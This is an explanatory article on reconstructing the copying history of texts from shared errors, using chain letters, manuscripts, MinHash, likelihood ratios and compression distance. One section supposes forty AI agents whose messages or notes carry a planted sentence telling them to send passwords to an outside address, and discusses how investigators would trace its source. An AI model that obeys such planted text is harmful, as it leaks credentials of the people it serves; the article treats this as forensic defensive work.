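# Reconstructing who copied a text from whom by the changes each copy introduces

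## How copying leaves a record in a text

A chain letter includes a request to copy it and send the copies to other people. Anyone who copies one may misread a word, skip a line or improve a phrase, and people who copy from that copy reproduce the change. Researchers can therefore compare the surviving letters to work out which ones share a recent ancestor. Textual scholars have used this reasoning for handwritten books since the nineteenth century, and biologists use much the same reasoning for species. The method suits anything people copy from one another, such as petitions, memes and rumors, and it may also suit the text that AI systems pass among themselves.

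*Chain Letter Evolution* (VanArsdale, 1998) describes an archive of more than 900 dated chain letters that Daniel VanArsdale, a mathematician and folklorist, began collecting in 1973. Letters spanning decades repeat the story of a general in the Philippines who receives the letter, wins a large sum, neglects to send out copies and then suffers misfortune.

| Date of letter | Who | What he lost | How long after receiving the letter |
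|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | General Walsh | his life | 6 days |
| 1974 | General Walsh | his life | six days |
| 1979 | General Welch | his life | six days |
| 1989 | Gene Welch | his wife | 51 days |

Hundreds of lost letters probably lie between each of these and the next, since VanArsdale estimates about a week between receipts. Some of the changes are still easy to guess. "Gen." is one letter short of "Gene", and "life" is one letter away from "wife". VanArsdale attributes the 51 days to a worn photocopy, and owns a copy on which the x of "six" has almost disappeared.

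The "51 days" wording also shows how copies inherit earlier changes. Around 1988 someone added a story about a Californian woman who put off sending the letter and had to pay for expensive car repairs. The earliest letter with the car story still has "six days", and every letter in the archive with "51 days" also has the car story. Most likely one person misread "six" while retyping a letter that already contained the car story, and all the "51 days" letters descend from that copy.

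Chain letters themselves are much older. "Letters from Heaven", supposedly written by God and often containing a command to publish them, go back in Europe to at least the sixth century. Charity appeals that asked for a set number of copies were common in the United States by 1888. The earliest American luck letter in the archive, from January 1906, is a short prayer to send to nine people over nine days, with great joy for those who comply and misfortune for those who don't. Later versions dropped the religious language, and from the 1930s they named people who had won money or lost everything. The 1959 letter raised the quota to twenty copies and used the general's death to support the demand. By 1973 someone had put two different letters on one page. This is an example of mixing, or making one copy from two or more earlier ones. A 1979 copy of this double letter had a postscript ending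 in "It does work", which copyists soon shortened to "It works". Within a few years its descendants had replaced every comparable letter in the archive.

VanArsdale estimates that American adults received more than two billion luck letters between 1970 and 2000. The total is only a rough one, because it assumes a dozen letters per adult, which is a guess. The archive shows a clear decline afterwards, with 49 English-language luck letters from 1995–99 and two from 2005–09.

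Copying leaves a usable record only if it introduces changes and later copies preserve them, so the method of copying matters a great deal. Handwriting and typing constantly introduced errors. Photocopying introduced almost none at first, but after about fifteen rounds parts of the page became unreadable, and someone had to retype it, which added a batch of new errors. Email users usually forward a text exactly, so VanArsdale finds few variations in chain emails.

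### Four copies of one letter

An invented letter, short enough to check by eye, makes the reasoning easier to follow. The original, which the investigator never sees, reads:

> Send this to five friends by Friday noon. Anna Miller did and won 300 dollars.

Four copies survive.

| Copy | Text |
|---|---|
| A | Send this to five friends by Friday noon. Anne Millar did and won 300 dollars. |
| B | Send this to five friends by Friday noon. Anne Miller did and won 3000 dollars. |
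| C | Send this to six friends by Monday noon. Anna Miller did and won 300 dollars. |
| D | Send this to six friends by Friday. Anna Miller did and won 300 dollars. |

A *copy*, which textual scholars call a "witness", is one surviving instance of a text that someone passed on. A *variant* is a distinct wording of the text, found in one or more copies. Ten photocopies of a letter, for example, are ten copies of one variant. A *mutation* is a change, accidental or deliberate, that someone makes while copying the text.

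Each of the four copies has two mutations. A and B share "Anne", C and D share "six", and no mutation appears in both pairs. In the simplest history, someone wrote "Anne" for "Anna", and A and B both descend from that copy, one with the further change "Millar" and the other with "3000". Someone else wrote "six", and C and D descend from that copy, C with a Monday deadline and D without "noon".

```
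              root: "Anna", "five"
              /                  \
         "Anne"                  "six"
         /    \                  /    \
  "Millar"   "3000"       "Monday"   no "noon"
      |         |             |          |
      A         B             C          D
```

This diagram, a *family tree*, shows which copies share more recent ancestors. Biologists call it a phylogeny, and manuscript scholars call it a stemma. Nobody has the "Anne" copy or the "six" copy, so the investigator infers them from their descendants.

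The point at the top is the *root*, the most recent common ancestor of the collected copies. It may not be the first version written. A collector who had only luck letters from the 1990s would trace them back to a root written in 1979 or later, because descendants of the "It works" letter had by then displaced all the others. The general's story had been circulating for at least twenty years before that root was written.

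A *transmission tree*, unlike a family tree, shows who passed the text to whom. Suppose Ruth wrote "Anne" and sent her letter to both Tom and Lena, who made A and B from it. Or suppose Ruth sent the letter only to Tom, who forwarded an exact photocopy to Lena before the two of them made A and B. Both cases produce the same texts and the same family tree, but the transmission trees differ because in the second case Lena got the letter from Tom.

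### Why shared errors count

Copies A, B and D all have "Friday", and C has "Monday", but D's closest relative is C. Sorting the copies by that word alone would wrongly group D with A and B. The three share "Friday" because nobody changed it on the way to any of them, which could be true of copies from anywhere in the tree. Someone must have introduced "six", however, and if that happened only once, every copy that has it descends from the copy where it first appeared.

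The central principle of the method is that only shared errors, not shared correct readings, show that copies are related. Paolo Chiesa explains it in a chapter of Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020). A "reading" is whatever a copy has at a given place in the text, and an "error" is any departure from the original, including a deliberate improvement. Chiesa adds that the error must be one that two copyists are unlikely to make independently and that a later copyist could not easily correct.

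Chiesa's example is Seneca's satire on the dead emperor Claudius, which survives in three main manuscripts. Two of them have the senseless "actibus" where the third has "ac talibus" ("and such"), so those two must share an ancestor that the third lacks. They also share the very common word "nimium" in place of the rarer "mimum", but Chiesa gives this little weight because two copyists could each have swapped an unfamiliar word for a familiar one. All three manuscripts have some form of "fama" (fame) where Seneca wrote "Fabam", part of the name of a lowbrow stage show. Their common ancestor therefore already contained a mistake, so the root of this tree is a later copy rather than Seneca's own text.

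Long omissions are good evidence of who copied from whom, because a later copyist cannot restore the missing words without consulting another copy. Roelli's *On the Usability of Available Digital Tools for Reconstructive Textual Editing* describes the eye-skip, in which a phrase occurs twice close together and the copyist's eye jumps from the first occurrence to the second, so everything in between is left out. However, two copyists may independently skip at the same place.

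By these standards the evidence in the four letters is weak. Many people would write "Anne" for "Anna", and two copyists might well have done so independently. A shared error as odd as "51 days" would be stronger evidence, and a real luck letter of 350 words has far more room for one. The principle also works only if the investigator can tell the error from the original, which is easy here because the original is printed above the copies, but often hard with a real letter.

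Scholars often name the method after Karl Lachmann, a German editor of classical and medieval texts, but Odd Einar Haugen points out in *The genealogical method* that Lachmann never drew a family tree of manuscripts. Carl Johan Schlyter had printed one in 1827, for a medieval Swedish law code. Haugen dates the first full use of shared errors to 1872, when Gaston Paris and Léopold Pannier edited the Old French legend of Saint Alexis. In 1950 the taxonomist Willi Hennig gave biology an explicit version of the method, grouping species by the new features they share and disregarding the old ones. For example, the TalkOrigins Archive's *Introduction to Phylogenetics* notes that hair distinguishes mammals from other animals with backbones, while the backbone is common to them all. The two methods are similar enough that Charles Bennett, Ming Li and Bin Ma could later use biologists' methods on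 33 chain letters.

### Three histories behind the same words

When the same text turns up in many hands, it may have arrived there in very different ways.

A text may have passed along a chain of people or agents. Each passage from one to the next is a *hop*, and changes accumulate in order along the chain. If the first person writes "Anne Miller", the second writes "Anne Millar", and the third keeps "Anne Millar" but gives her 3000 dollars, each text contains the changes made in the one before it.

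Many recipients may instead have got the text directly from a *common source*, meaning one sender, script or document. In November 1948 someone sent the syndicated columnist Billy Rose a moral tale called "Food for Thought", about tycoons who had ended up in prison, in debt or dead by suicide. VanArsdale found scores of newspaper printings of the tale, many of them identical to the one in Rose's column. Presumably many of those papers took the text from the syndicate, not from each other. Papers that copy from a common source all repeat its mistakes, but a misprint made by one of them doesn't spread to the others.

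The third history is *independent repetition*, in which people produce the same wording more than once without copying. VanArsdale finds that "Philippines" and "receive" are repeatedly misspelled in the same ways. Copyists in separate lines of descent also cut the story of an unbeliever who threw the letter away and died, presumably because they disliked passing on a death threat. However, two people are unlikely to compose the same entire luck letter independently.

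Real cases combine these patterns. A luck letter passes from one person to the next, but a sender who meets the quota of twenty copies is also a common source for twenty people.

### When the copyists are AI agents

An *agent* is a language model (a program that produces text in response to text) that uses tools, files and messages over many steps. At each step, software gives the model its instructions, the messages it has received and the contents of any files it has opened. The model writes text, and the software runs any commands in it. A sentence passes between agents when one agent writes it and the software later includes it in the text it gives another agent.

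A text can pass between AI agents in several ways. One agent may send it to another in a message, or write it to a shared file that becomes a common source for dozens of others. Many agents also have a memory, a set of notes that the software reloads in later sessions, so an instruction can go unused for a week and then reappear without anyone sending a new message. In each case, an agent may copy the text exactly, which introduces no mutations, or reword it, which may leave little of the original wording.

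Incidents in 2026 made tracing such text a practical problem. Suppose forty agents at a company start sending passwords to an outside address, and each has a sentence in its messages or notes telling it to do so. If the sentence was passed from agent to agent, the investigator has to trace it back through each of those steps to whoever introduced it. Removing the sentence from one agent does little good while the others are still passing it on.

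If all forty agents read the text in the same document, the remedy is to remove that document and find out who wrote it. An investigator who mistakenly thought the agents had copied the text from one another in a chain would probably accuse whichever agent opened the document first, and leave the document in place for the next agent to read.

Independent repetition is a more serious possibility among agents than among people. Forty agents may all run on the same model, with the same instructions and task, and may write nearly the same sentence without any contact. In that case, there is no first agent that the others copied. The cause is the model or the task, so new agents can produce the sentence again even after someone deletes every copy.

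## Establishing that the texts were copied at all

A program that builds family trees of texts will build one even if the texts are unrelated. Given a chain letter, a parking notice, a recipe and a sonnet, it will pair the two that happen to share the most words and give them a common ancestor that never existed. The tree looks just like one built from real copies, so an investigator first has to show that the texts are copies.

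### Collecting candidates

Copyists change words, so a search for one exact sentence misses many of its copies. Researchers usually break each text into overlapping sequences of a few words and look for texts that share many sequences. "Send this to five friends" contains three three-word sequences: "Send this to", "this to five" and "to five friends". The standard score, Jaccard similarity, is the number of sequences that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

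Copies A and B of the invented letter differ in two of their fifteen words. Each copy has 13 three-word sequences. A and B share eight of the 18 distinct sequences between them, so their similarity is 8/18, or 0.44. A and C differ in four words and share only four of 22, a similarity of 0.18. The score drops quickly because changing one word can alter three sequences.

Comparing every pair in a collection of millions of texts would take too long, so large searches use MinHash. A formula turns each sequence into a scrambled number, and the software keeps only the lowest number from each text. The lowest number in the two texts combined is equally likely to come from any of their sequences, so the chance that both texts have the same lowest number equals their Jaccard similarity. *Identifying Duplicate and Contradictory Information in Wikipedia* (2014) credits the proof to Broder. Repeating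 this with many formulas and counting how often the lowest numbers match gives a good estimate of the similarity.

*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a way to clean up the text used to train language models. The method applies 112 formulas to each document's five-character sequences, producing 14 groups of eight numbers. Two documents become candidates if all eight numbers match in at least one group, so a pair with a similarity of 0.3 has about one chance in a thousand of qualifying. Candidates count as near-duplicates if their estimated similarity exceeds 0.8.

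Real copies often score low on measures of shared wording. For *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022), people read every front-page article from 973 American newspapers on four days and grouped those that came from the same original story. Two versions of the same story had an average similarity of 0.30 in three-word sequences, and 19% of the pairs had no ten-word sequence in common. Local editors had shortened the stories, and scanning had garbled some words.

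A high threshold therefore discards the most altered copies, which hold much of the evidence about descent. A low one admits unrelated texts, and a single false match can join texts that have nothing in common. If text B resembles both A and C, software that groups all linked texts will put A and C together. When Silcock and colleagues ran a MinHash search on ten million articles, the average group had 11.55 members, compared with 6.3 in the hand-sorted sample, probably because false links had merged separate stories. On modern web news, a neural network they had trained to recognize copies returned some enormous groups made up mostly of templated articles, such as obituaries and crime reports.

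In *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) set a very low threshold for textual overlap when they collected memes that Facebook users had copied and pasted. They required some overlap in single words as well as in four-word sequences, so that an unrelated post wouldn't be included because of one rare phrase. They also began with posts containing an instruction such as "copy" or "repost", so a copy whose author had deleted the instruction presumably never entered the collection.

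### Weighing the readings two texts share

Once the candidates are in hand, the investigator compares two explanations of what they have in common. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much better copying explains the shared readings than independent writing does:

```
                     probability of the shared readings if copied
likelihood ratio = --------------------------------------------------------
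                   probability of the shared readings if written separately
```

Suppose a reading in one text would almost certainly appear in a copy of it, while someone writing independently would produce it with probability *p*. Finding the reading in both texts then favors copying by a likelihood ratio of about 1/*p*. If several shared readings are independent of one another, their ratios multiply.

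Shared readings are stronger evidence of copying when independent writers are less likely to produce them. Three shared slips, each of which an independent writer would make one time in a hundred, favor copying by 100 × 100 × 100, or a million to one. Three shared phrasings, each of which 60% of writers would choose anyway, favor copying by only (1/0.6)³, or about 4.6 to one.

Textual scholars make the same distinction without the numbers, using the term "polygenesis" for an error that several copyists make independently (University of Helsinki, *Polygenesis*). In VanArsdale's luck letters, the misspellings of "receive" have a high *p* and "51 days" has a very low one. Adamic and colleagues found a similar effect in a Facebook game that asked people to copy a sentence and add their place of birth. Many players independently produced identical posts because many people are born in large cities.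 Two posts that name the same tiny village are therefore much stronger evidence of copying than two that name Chicago.

Copying doesn't always preserve a reading, especially when AI agents reword what they pass on. If an agent keeps a slip only 30% of the time, a slip with a *p* of 0.01 favors copying by 0.3/0.01, or 30 to one, instead of 100 to one. Counting only the matches overstates the case for copying, because disagreements are evidence against it. Suppose copying preserves a phrase 95% of the time and 60% of independent writers would choose it. A text that lacks the phrase then favors independent writing by 0.40/0.05, or eight to one, which more than cancels three matches on equally common phrases.

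The likelihood ratio also has to be large enough to outweigh the initial odds against copying. The newspaper test set held 54,996 pairs of true copies and nearly 101 million pairs of unrelated articles, so the odds against copying for a pair drawn at random were about 1,800 to one. A likelihood ratio of 4.6 reduces them to roughly 400 to one against, while a ratio of a million to one makes them about 545 to one in favor. Someone who searches a huge collection for the closest match has to start from odds like these, because a search that large will turn up some coincidences. The initial odds are much more favorable to copying when two agents share a folder.

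### Planted errors

Publishers of maps and directories sometimes plant errors to catch copyists. If a mapmaker adds a street that doesn't exist, a rival who surveys the town independently has practically no chance of drawing the same one. Because *p* is so close to zero, a single planted entry can be enough to establish copying.

Four such entries were part of the evidence in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co.* (1991). Rural, a Kansas telephone company, refused to license its listings to Feist, which published a directory for a wider area. Feist used them anyway. Its staff investigated 4,935 of the listings, but 1,309 entries in Feist's directory were still identical to Rural's, including the four that Rural had invented.

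The U.S. Supreme Court had no doubt that Feist had copied, but still ruled in its favor because names, towns and telephone numbers are facts, and copyright protects only what an author originates. The planted entries therefore proved copying but not infringement. The opinion also gives an example of texts that match without copying, in which two poets who know nothing of each other write identical poems. Both poems count as original because neither poet copied.

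A planted error also doesn't show whether the rival copied it directly or through a third publisher, or how much else the rival copied. Most of Feist's 46,878 listings, for example, came from outside Rural's area. An invented entry can also become true. In the 1920s a map company made up a hamlet called Agloe, New York, and a nearby fishing lodge later adopted the name. After that, a surveyor could have put Agloe on a map without copying anyone.

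### Readings that come together

Multiplying the factors is valid only if the readings are independent. Suppose one writer in a hundred spells "receive" as "recieve", and two letters both have the misspelling in the same three places. Treating these as three independent slips gives a ratio of a million to one. But a person who misspells the word once will probably misspell it every time, so the second and third misspellings add almost nothing, and the true ratio is close to 100 to one. In general, the investigator should use the probability of the first reading, then the probability of the second *given the first*, and so on.

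With language models the error can be far larger, because each word a model writes depends on the words before it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which the AI company Thinking Machines ran one model 1,000 times on the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman", always taking the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). The answers were each 1,000 tokens long, yet there were only 80 distinct texts among them, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

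Two of those answers could match for 1,000 tokens without either being copied from the other. A match on the most common text has a *p* of 0.078 and favors copying by only about 13 to one. An investigator who split that text into a hundred phrases and multiplied their factors could get an enormous number from the same evidence.

Thinking Machines asked a language model the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A match between two answers in the opening is therefore no evidence that one was copied from the other, and a match on "Queens" is almost none. A match on "New York City" is stronger evidence, because it is about 125 times as likely if one answer was copied from the other as it is if both were generated independently. The answers varied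 only because the server's rounding depended on how many requests it was handling at once. When Thinking Machines removed that dependence, all 1,000 answers were identical, so even a word-for-word match between two of them would be no evidence of copying.

### Agents that run on the same model

Agents usually choose their words with some randomness, which reduces the repetition but leaves much of it. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models in the Qwen family produced an identical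 motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

The average of about 0.8 is far above the 0.1 to 0.2 scored by answers to different requests, but much of that similarity comes from answering the same question. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the average with 15 newer models, then looked in the original answers for pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Two agents on the same task would be expected to score high on this measure, so a high score can't show that one copied the other.

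Particular readings are more useful because the investigator can count them. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label what each of 750 answers compared time to, and the counts of these labels convert directly into likelihood ratios.

| Time compared to | Share of answers (*p*) | Factor in favor of copying (1/*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| a river | 80.5% | 1.2 |
| a weaver | 13.6% | 7 |
| a train | 4.1% | 24 |
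| a candle | 2.3% | 44 |

These values hold only for that set of models and that request. Weaving appeared in 3.3% of the 2,150 answers that Jiang's team had collected from older models with a slightly different wording of the request, which would raise its factor from 7 to 30. Five of the 15 newer models tended to list several metaphors at once, and those five supplied most of the rare metaphors. The candle may therefore be much rarer than 2.3% for a model that offers only one metaphor.

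An investigator therefore has to estimate *p* from the model that the suspect agents used. To do this, the investigator runs the same version of the model many times with the same instructions, task, tools and settings, but without the suspect text or anything derived from it. The estimate of *p* is the share of runs that still produce the reading. Small differences in the setup can change the estimate. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests to ask for more originality, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify.

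Suppose the sentence found in the forty agents' notes tells them to send the passwords to "the overnight desk", and none of 300 unexposed runs contains that phrase. Zero cases in *N* runs means, with 95% confidence, that *p*, the probability of the phrase appearing in an unexposed run, is below about 3/*N*. Here that limit is 1%, so the phrase favors copying by at least 100 to one. If the sentence has three odd phrases, the safest approach is to count the runs in which all three appear together, because that count accounts for any dependence among them. But supporting odds of a million to one this way would take about three million runs with no cases. With fewer runs, the investigator has to multiply separate estimates and argue that the phrases are independent. *Beyond One Output* (2026) describes a way to display many answers together so that a person can see where they branch and converge,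 which may help in finding phrases that depend on each other.

Forty agents using the phrase don't provide forty times as much evidence as one, because the same error can affect them all. If the test runs left out a line of the real instructions that prompts a model to mention an overnight desk, the estimate of *p* is wrong for all forty. The suspect text may also have been in the model's training data, in which case the unexposed runs may reproduce it too, and the agents needn't have got it from one another.

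### Telling a chain from a common source

Even a likelihood ratio of a million to one in favor of copying shows only that the texts share an origin. If forty agents have the same sentence word for word, they may all have copied it from a single document, or each may have copied it from another agent in a chain without changing it. Both explanations fit the match equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is about one.

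*agreement in error and common origin* (2013), a blog post by a teacher of Greek, gives a small example. A student spotted a misprint in the teacher's handout, and the teacher found the same misprint in a printed edition of the text by Holmes. The teacher first thought that he and Holmes could not both be wrong, but most likely both had pasted from the same file. The handout came from a CD-ROM of Greek texts, and the preface to Holmes's edition thanked the makers of that CD-ROM for technical help.

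The problem is much larger on Moltbook, a discussion site where the posters are AI agents. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) found that 34.1% of the messages from the site's first three and a half days were exact duplicates, and that seven templates made up 16.1% of all messages. Other text was repeated in long loops, and Holtz could not tell whether a spammer had coordinated it or the models had got stuck. The non-duplicate messages shared very little wording, so there were few intermediate versions from which to work out a history.

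When the copies differ, nested mutations (each text keeps the earlier changes and adds another) suggest a chain, while copies made separately from a common source each have their own changes. If two copies share an error and each also has errors the other lacks, the University of Helsinki's *Error, conjunctive* concludes that neither comes from the other and that both go back to a common ancestor. Nesting can also appear when no agent has copied from another, if someone keeps editing a shared document while agents are reading it. Early readers then pick up one change and later readers two. The document's version history would show this.

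Timing can rule out some routes, since nobody can copy a text that doesn't exist yet. It also helps to check whether a text keeps spreading after a suspected source stops posting. On Moltbook, an invitation asked agents to spread it, but posts responding to it died away once seven automated accounts stopped posting. *Mind Viruses* (2026) takes this as evidence that the agents weren't passing the invitation on among themselves.

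Records of who read what are even better evidence. Adamic and colleagues checked whether each Facebook user's friends had posted a meme before the user did. If fewer than half of a meme's posts followed a friend's post, they judged that people were probably also getting it from outside the network. For AI agents, the software can log every message and file it gives to the model, which shows exposure more directly than a list of friends does. An agent that wrote the sentence before any of its inputs contained it can't have copied it from them. An agent that read the sentence first may have copied it or might have written it anyway, and the unexposed runs show how likely the second possibility is.

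## Measuring how far the copies differ

Once an investigator knows that the texts are copies, the next step is to find which are most alike. A program can compare whole texts and give each pair a number, the *distance* between them. Or the investigator can list the places where the copies vary and record what each copy has there. For the four invented letters, the list has six features.

| Feature | A | B | C | D |
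|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of friends | five | five | six | six |
| Day | Friday | Friday | Monday | Friday |
| "noon" | present | present | present | absent |
| First name | Anne | Anne | Anna | Anna |
| Surname | Millar | Miller | Miller | Miller |
| Dollars | 300 | 3000 | 300 | 300 |

The list keeps details that a distance discards. A distance counts the new "six" that C and D share the same way as the unchanged "Friday" that D shares with A and B. However, somebody has to decide what goes on the list, which is slow for long texts and partly a matter of judgment. A program can calculate distances between hundreds of texts without those decisions.

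### Counting edits

*Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. V. I. Levenshtein introduced it in a 1965 paper on correcting errors in transmitted codes. Berger, Waterman and Yu (2020) call the paper a landmark.

If we count in words, turning A into B takes two substitutions ("Miller" for "Millar" and "3000" for "300"). Turning C into D takes one substitution ("Friday" for "Monday") and one deletion ("noon"). Turning A into D takes four edits, because the number of friends, the first name and the surname all change and "noon" disappears.

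| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

For longer texts, a program finds the smallest number by filling in a grid. Each cell, *d*(*i*, *j*), holds the distance between the first *i* words of one text and the first *j* words of the other. The program calculates it from three neighboring cells:

```
d(i, j) = the smallest of
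          d(i-1, j) + 1      (delete a word)
          d(i, j-1) + 1      (insert a word)
          d(i-1, j-1) + c    (c = 0 if the two words match, 1 if not)
```

The cells along the edges are easy to fill in, since turning *i* words into nothing takes *i* deletions. The last cell holds the distance between the complete texts.

The distances depend on whether the program counts words or characters. If it counts characters, A and B are still two edits apart, but C and D are eight apart, because it takes three edits to change "Monday" to "Friday" and five to remove "noon" and the space before it. C is also eight edits from both A and B, so it no longer looks closer to D than to A or B. Counting words works better here because the person who dropped "noon" made one change, which counting characters treats as five.

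Edit distance also handles rearranged text badly. If someone moved the letter's second sentence in front of the first, the program would have to delete that sentence's seven words and insert them again, for a distance of 14. Two letters of that length with no words in common would be only 15 apart.

### Letting one text help compress another

Compression programs such as zip shrink a file by finding repetition in it. When a passage occurs twice, the program can store it once and refer back to it the second time. Two texts that share passages therefore take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately, even if the passages come in a different order.

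*Normalized compression distance* turns this saving into a number. *C*(*x*) is the compressed size of text *x*, and *C*(*xy*) is the compressed size of the two texts joined together:

```
           C(xy) - min(C(x), C(y))
distance = -----------------------
              max(C(x), C(y))
```

Suppose one letter compresses to 1,000 bytes, another to 900, and the two together to 1,150. The distance is (1,150 − 900) / 1,000, or 0.25. If the letters had nothing in common, the joint file would take 1,900 bytes and the distance would be 1. If they were identical, an ideal compressor would need no extra space for the second, and the distance would be 0.

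The ideal compressor would reduce every text to the shortest program that could produce it. The length of that program is called the text's Kolmogorov complexity. No program can calculate that length for every text, so the distance depends on which compressor the investigator uses. Measuring the distance also requires longer texts than the four invented letters, which have fewer than 90 characters each and so contain little repetition for a compressor to find.

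### Thirty-three luck letters

*Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories* (Bennett, Li and Ma, 2003) applied this idea to paper luck letters that Charles Bennett had collected between 1980 and 1995. Only 14 of the letters had dates, because the collection started as a hobby.

The study used 33 different letters in English, each about 2,000 characters long. It left out four in French, one in Dutch and one in German, although all six clearly shared an ancestor with the rest. Nearly all the English letters were faded photocopies of typed pages. The English letters had 15 different titles, 25 different names for the letter's original author and 23 for an office employee in one of the stories.

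Bennett and his colleagues retyped each letter as one string of lowercase characters, without dates, marginal notes or paragraph breaks. They first tried multiple alignment, a standard method for comparing genes, which lines up matching stretches of all the texts in the same order. It failed on two letters, L12 and L26, because someone had rearranged their sentences. Even without those two, the tree it produced looked wrong. It put L6, L7 and L13 close together, apparently because they were short and so had fewer places to differ.

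They therefore measured *relatedness*, the percentage by which the two separately compressed sizes, added together, exceed the joint size:

```
              C(x) + C(y) - C(xy)
relatedness = -------------------
                    C(xy)
```

Relatedness runs from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones, the reverse of a distance. The letters of 1,000 and 900 bytes in the earlier example have a relatedness of 750/1,150, or 0.65. They compressed the letters with GenCompress, which Chen, Kwong and Li had designed for DNA. It looks for approximate repeats as well as exact ones, which suits copied letters because a sentence with one altered name is still an approximate repeat.

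The 33 letters make 528 pairs to compare. According to the lecture slides *Phylogeny*, standard software then built a tree from the comparisons using a method called neighbor joining. The researchers' main decision was where to put the root, and they chose a spot near L15, one of the two oldest dated letters.

The program nearly always grouped letters that shared a distinctive wording, although nobody had specified which wordings to look for. The tree separated an older group of letters from the newer ones, and several features changed at the point where the two groups divide.

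| Feature | Older letters | Newer letters |
|---|---|---|
| Title | a religious prayer | "With love all things are possible" at first |
| Where the letter came from | the Netherlands | New England |
| Man in the Philippines | General Welch, or a similar name | Gene Welch |
| What he lost | his life | his wife |
| "For no reason should it be broken" | present | absent |

There are a few exceptions. Nobody dies in L12 or L26, and L29 doesn't fit the pattern for "life" and "wife". But the table shows why one change can require another. The older letters then mention something the general did "before his death". The newer ones have "before her death", because the sentence makes no sense if "wife" replaces "life" and "his" stays. Edit distance counts two changes here, although the second only repairs the sentence after the first.

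On one branch of the newer letters, a sum of $70,000 became $470,000 and a mention of St. Jude appeared. Most letters on that branch also have the car story and "51 days". The tree places those two changes at the same point because 33 letters were too few to separate them, but VanArsdale's larger archive shows that the car story came first.

The tree also helped answer VanArsdale's question of whether the title "With love all things are possible" came before or after "Kiss someone you love when you get this letter and make magic". The older letters give the general $775,000, the "Love" letters $7,755,000 and nearly all the "Kiss" letters $7,755. If "Love" came first, one copyist added a 5 and another later dropped three zeros, which makes four edits. The opposite order takes six edits and requires a copyist to add back three zeros that another had removed. Bennett and colleagues therefore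 concluded that "Love" came first.

Names and sums changed most, presumably because a copyist who mistypes an unfamiliar name has no way to notice the error. The office employee was Carlo Dadditt in some letters and Craduit, Davitt or Brandt in others. The instructions that kept the letter circulating hardly changed. A distance based on the whole text combines the fast-changing and slow-changing parts.

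One letter, L28, didn't fit. It belongs to the St. Jude branch and has the car story, but it also has the old sum of $70,000 and the name "Gen. Welch", which otherwise appears only in the older group. Bennett and colleagues thought it unbelievable that both old readings had reappeared by chance, and concluded that someone had combined two letters when writing L28 or its close relative L21.

A copyist could have restored the general's name from memory, without seeing a second letter. On the *Chain Letters Home Page*, Bennett, Li and Ma (1999) quote a reader whose copy had "Gene Wall". When she showed it to a friend, he objected that the name should be "General Walsh" and called the letter a fake. A copyist who also remembered the name might well have corrected it, though probably not the sum of money too.

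### What compression distance misses

David Morrison, who writes a blog on phylogenetic networks, objects in *Phylogenetics of chain letters* (2019) that the chain-letter study never defined any features. Compression measures all similarity between two letters, including text that both merely kept from the original.

The four invented letters show how this can mislead. Suppose the writer of C had made five further changes. C would then be seven edits from D, while A and B would each still be only four. A and B would seem to be D's nearest relatives just because all three had changed less than C. Some tree-building methods correct for such uneven rates by using all the distances together, but they still can't distinguish old agreements from new ones.

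Morrison also drew a network from the same chain-letter distances. Unlike a tree, a network can show conflicting relationships, and this one showed many. It had a few reasonably clear groups, but L2, L13, L23 and L31 didn't clearly belong to any. Morrison concluded that nobody knows whether the published tree shows the letters' real history.

The shared changes are some evidence that it does. "St. Jude" and $470,000 are the kind of new reading that Morrison asks for, and neither appears outside its own branch. But Bennett and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the tree, which makes them a weaker test than examples chosen beforehand.

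Morrison notes in *Non-model distances in phylogenetics* (2014) that the compression program CompLearn came last in the main ranking of a contest for reconstructing how texts descend, which used texts with a known history. Merivuori and Roos investigated why in *Some Observations on the Applicability of Normalized Compression Distance to Stemmatology*. They used a text that people had copied by hand 67 times for the purpose, so the true family tree was known. The program received 37 of the copies, some with large parts missing.

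The tree was scored by taking three copies at a time and checking whether it correctly showed which of two copies was closer to the third. CompLearn scored 53%, compared with about 50% for guessing and 76% for the best known method. CompLearn tended to group incomplete copies together even if they came from different branches.

Suppose damage to two copies of a 1,000-word text destroys the same 200 words in both and a different 50 in each. Each copy then has 750 words, of which only 50 are missing from the other. If the surviving text is nearly identical and compressed size is proportional to length, the formula gives a distance of 50/750, or about 0.07, between the damaged copies, and 250/1,000, or 0.25, between either one and an undamaged copy. The damaged copies therefore look closely related even if one of them was copied directly from the undamaged copy.

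Compression distance can't distinguish this kind of damage from an omission that a copyist made and later copies inherited. Messages between AI agents would have the same problem if software cut them all off at a fixed length.

Merivuori and Roos filled each gap with words chosen at random from the same place in other copies, which raised the score from 53% to 61%. They had to align the texts first, which gives up one of compression's main advantages. They called filling the gaps a partial fix, and the score was still well below 76%.

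### Coding stories by what happens in them

Both edit distance and compression distance rely on shared wording, which may disappear when people retell a story or rumor. Suppose someone receives letter D and tells a friend about it:

> Half a dozen people need to hear this before the weekend. A woman called Anna told hers, and she made three hundred bucks.

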